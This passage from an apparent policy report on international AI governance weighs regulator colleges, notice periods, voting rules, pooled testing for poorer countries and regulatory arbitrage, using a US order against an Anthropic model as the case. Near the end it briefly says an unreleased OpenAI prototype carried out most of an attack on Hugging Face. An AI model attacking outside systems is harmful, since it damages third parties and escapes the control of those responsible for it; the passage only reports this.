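Trager and colleagues propose requiring a certificate for access to sensitive exports, but the certificate wouldn't guarantee access. The Commerce Department could still have refused Sweden and Canada, even though both would presumably have qualified for certification.

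A college would have given other governments notice. Swedish financial supervisors could have spent Friday evening warning payment companies, and the Canadian member could have asked why the order covered Canadians. The notice would have been short, since Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes, and the United States would still have made the decision.

In the EU's ordinary dispute procedure, objections take four weeks and a ruling takes at least another month if the Board uses its full time. By then Fable 5 would have been back for more than a month. In urgent cases the Board has two weeks, so it would have ruled by 26 June. If it had ruled against the order and Anthropic had restored the model the next day, users would have got it back four days earlier than they did.

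An international agency could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The United States could have ignored the result, but other governments would have known about it too.

The most realistic gains are therefore notice, reasons and an outside test. These leave the final decision with the home country, so Washington could grant them without giving up much.

### Sovereignty and the weight of the home country

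Voting rules take power from the home country, which will object the most. User countries have less to lose because they already lack a veto over a hosted model. But a vote could require a country to allow a model it considers dangerous. Voting could sensibly be limited to changes that affect everyone, such as changes to the weights, while each country keeps the right to block the service or require a stricter filter on its own territory. Countries used a similar right over their own airspace when they grounded the 737 MAX.

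Home-country dominance is harder to fix. The country where a company is legally based doesn't always have the most influence over it. In November 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, Swift, a European company, cut off some Iranian banks even though the EU opposed the sanctions. A lead supervisor might therefore have friendly rules but little control over a company that fears the US government more.

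User countries have some bargaining power as customers. Froman argues that the order left them to choose between American models they could lose at any time and less advanced alternatives, many of them Chinese. He warns that some may choose independence even if the substitutes are worse. If an American government wants its allies to keep buying American AI, it has a reason to promise them notice and a hearing, and that reason will be stronger if the allies ask together.

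### Countries with few testers

Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in Geneva that developing countries generally lack the capacity for technical assessments, safety audits and standard-setting (Wang and Chen, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026). He heads a Shanghai institute and presented China as helping to close the gap, but other evidence supports his concern. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap in practice, since a country that can't test a model has to rely on others to judge whether it is safe.

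Trager and colleagues suggest that their international organisation could monitor companies for governments that ask, while those governments keep the power to punish. A poorer country will rarely have a hosted model's developer on its territory, so it would benefit more from shared tests in its languages and help inspecting local deployers.

Pooling investigations would also save money. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. If 30 countries had each repeated that work, they would have used $12 million worth, mostly to learn the same thing. One team could do the full investigation and two others could check parts of it. Smaller countries would still need a few experts of their own, or they wouldn't know which questions to ask.

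### Moving to a lenient country

A developer that dislikes one country's strict rules could move part of its work to another country and keep selling to the same customers. Moving a digital service costs less than moving car production, and the new host country may keep its rules loose because it gains jobs and taxes. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland's competition for technology companies as an example.

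They nevertheless consider such moves relatively rare, partly because governments can extend their laws abroad. American and European competition authorities, for example, began to punish companies for price-fixing that raised prices in their own markets, even when the companies had made the agreement elsewhere.

A leading AI developer would find it hard to leave the United States, where it has its staff and most of its computers, and it might need American permission to send its model's weights abroad. Moving one stage of the work would be easier. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and then offered the service to Europeans. A developer could similarly train a model in a country with loose rules and then offer it elsewhere.

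Laws that apply when a company offers a model in a market close much of this gap, but they don't cover a model the company keeps for itself. The OpenAI prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was such a model, so countries with few customers or developers would have had no legal authority over it until it harmed somebody within their borders.

### If a rival stays out

Trager and colleagues recommend that willing countries start without the others if necessary and admit them later. A small club can agree faster, and its members will share technical secrets more readily. But countries outside it will see the rules as less legitimate and may have less reason to follow them.

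According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, a researcher at the British think tank Chatham House and co-authors argue that worldwide coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The incidents of summer 2026 may have been a mild crisis of this kind, since the United States and China agreed on their incident channel soon afterwards. Relying on future crises to be as mild would be risky.

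Some countries' absence would matter more than others'. Without the United States, the other countries would have no lead supervisor able to command OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Commission could fill part of that role, but it couldn't keep a model running if the United States ordered it shut down.

If China didn't join, a college of regulators could still fully supervise the American hosted services. It would have much less control over Chinese models with published weights, whose training its members couldn't inspect.
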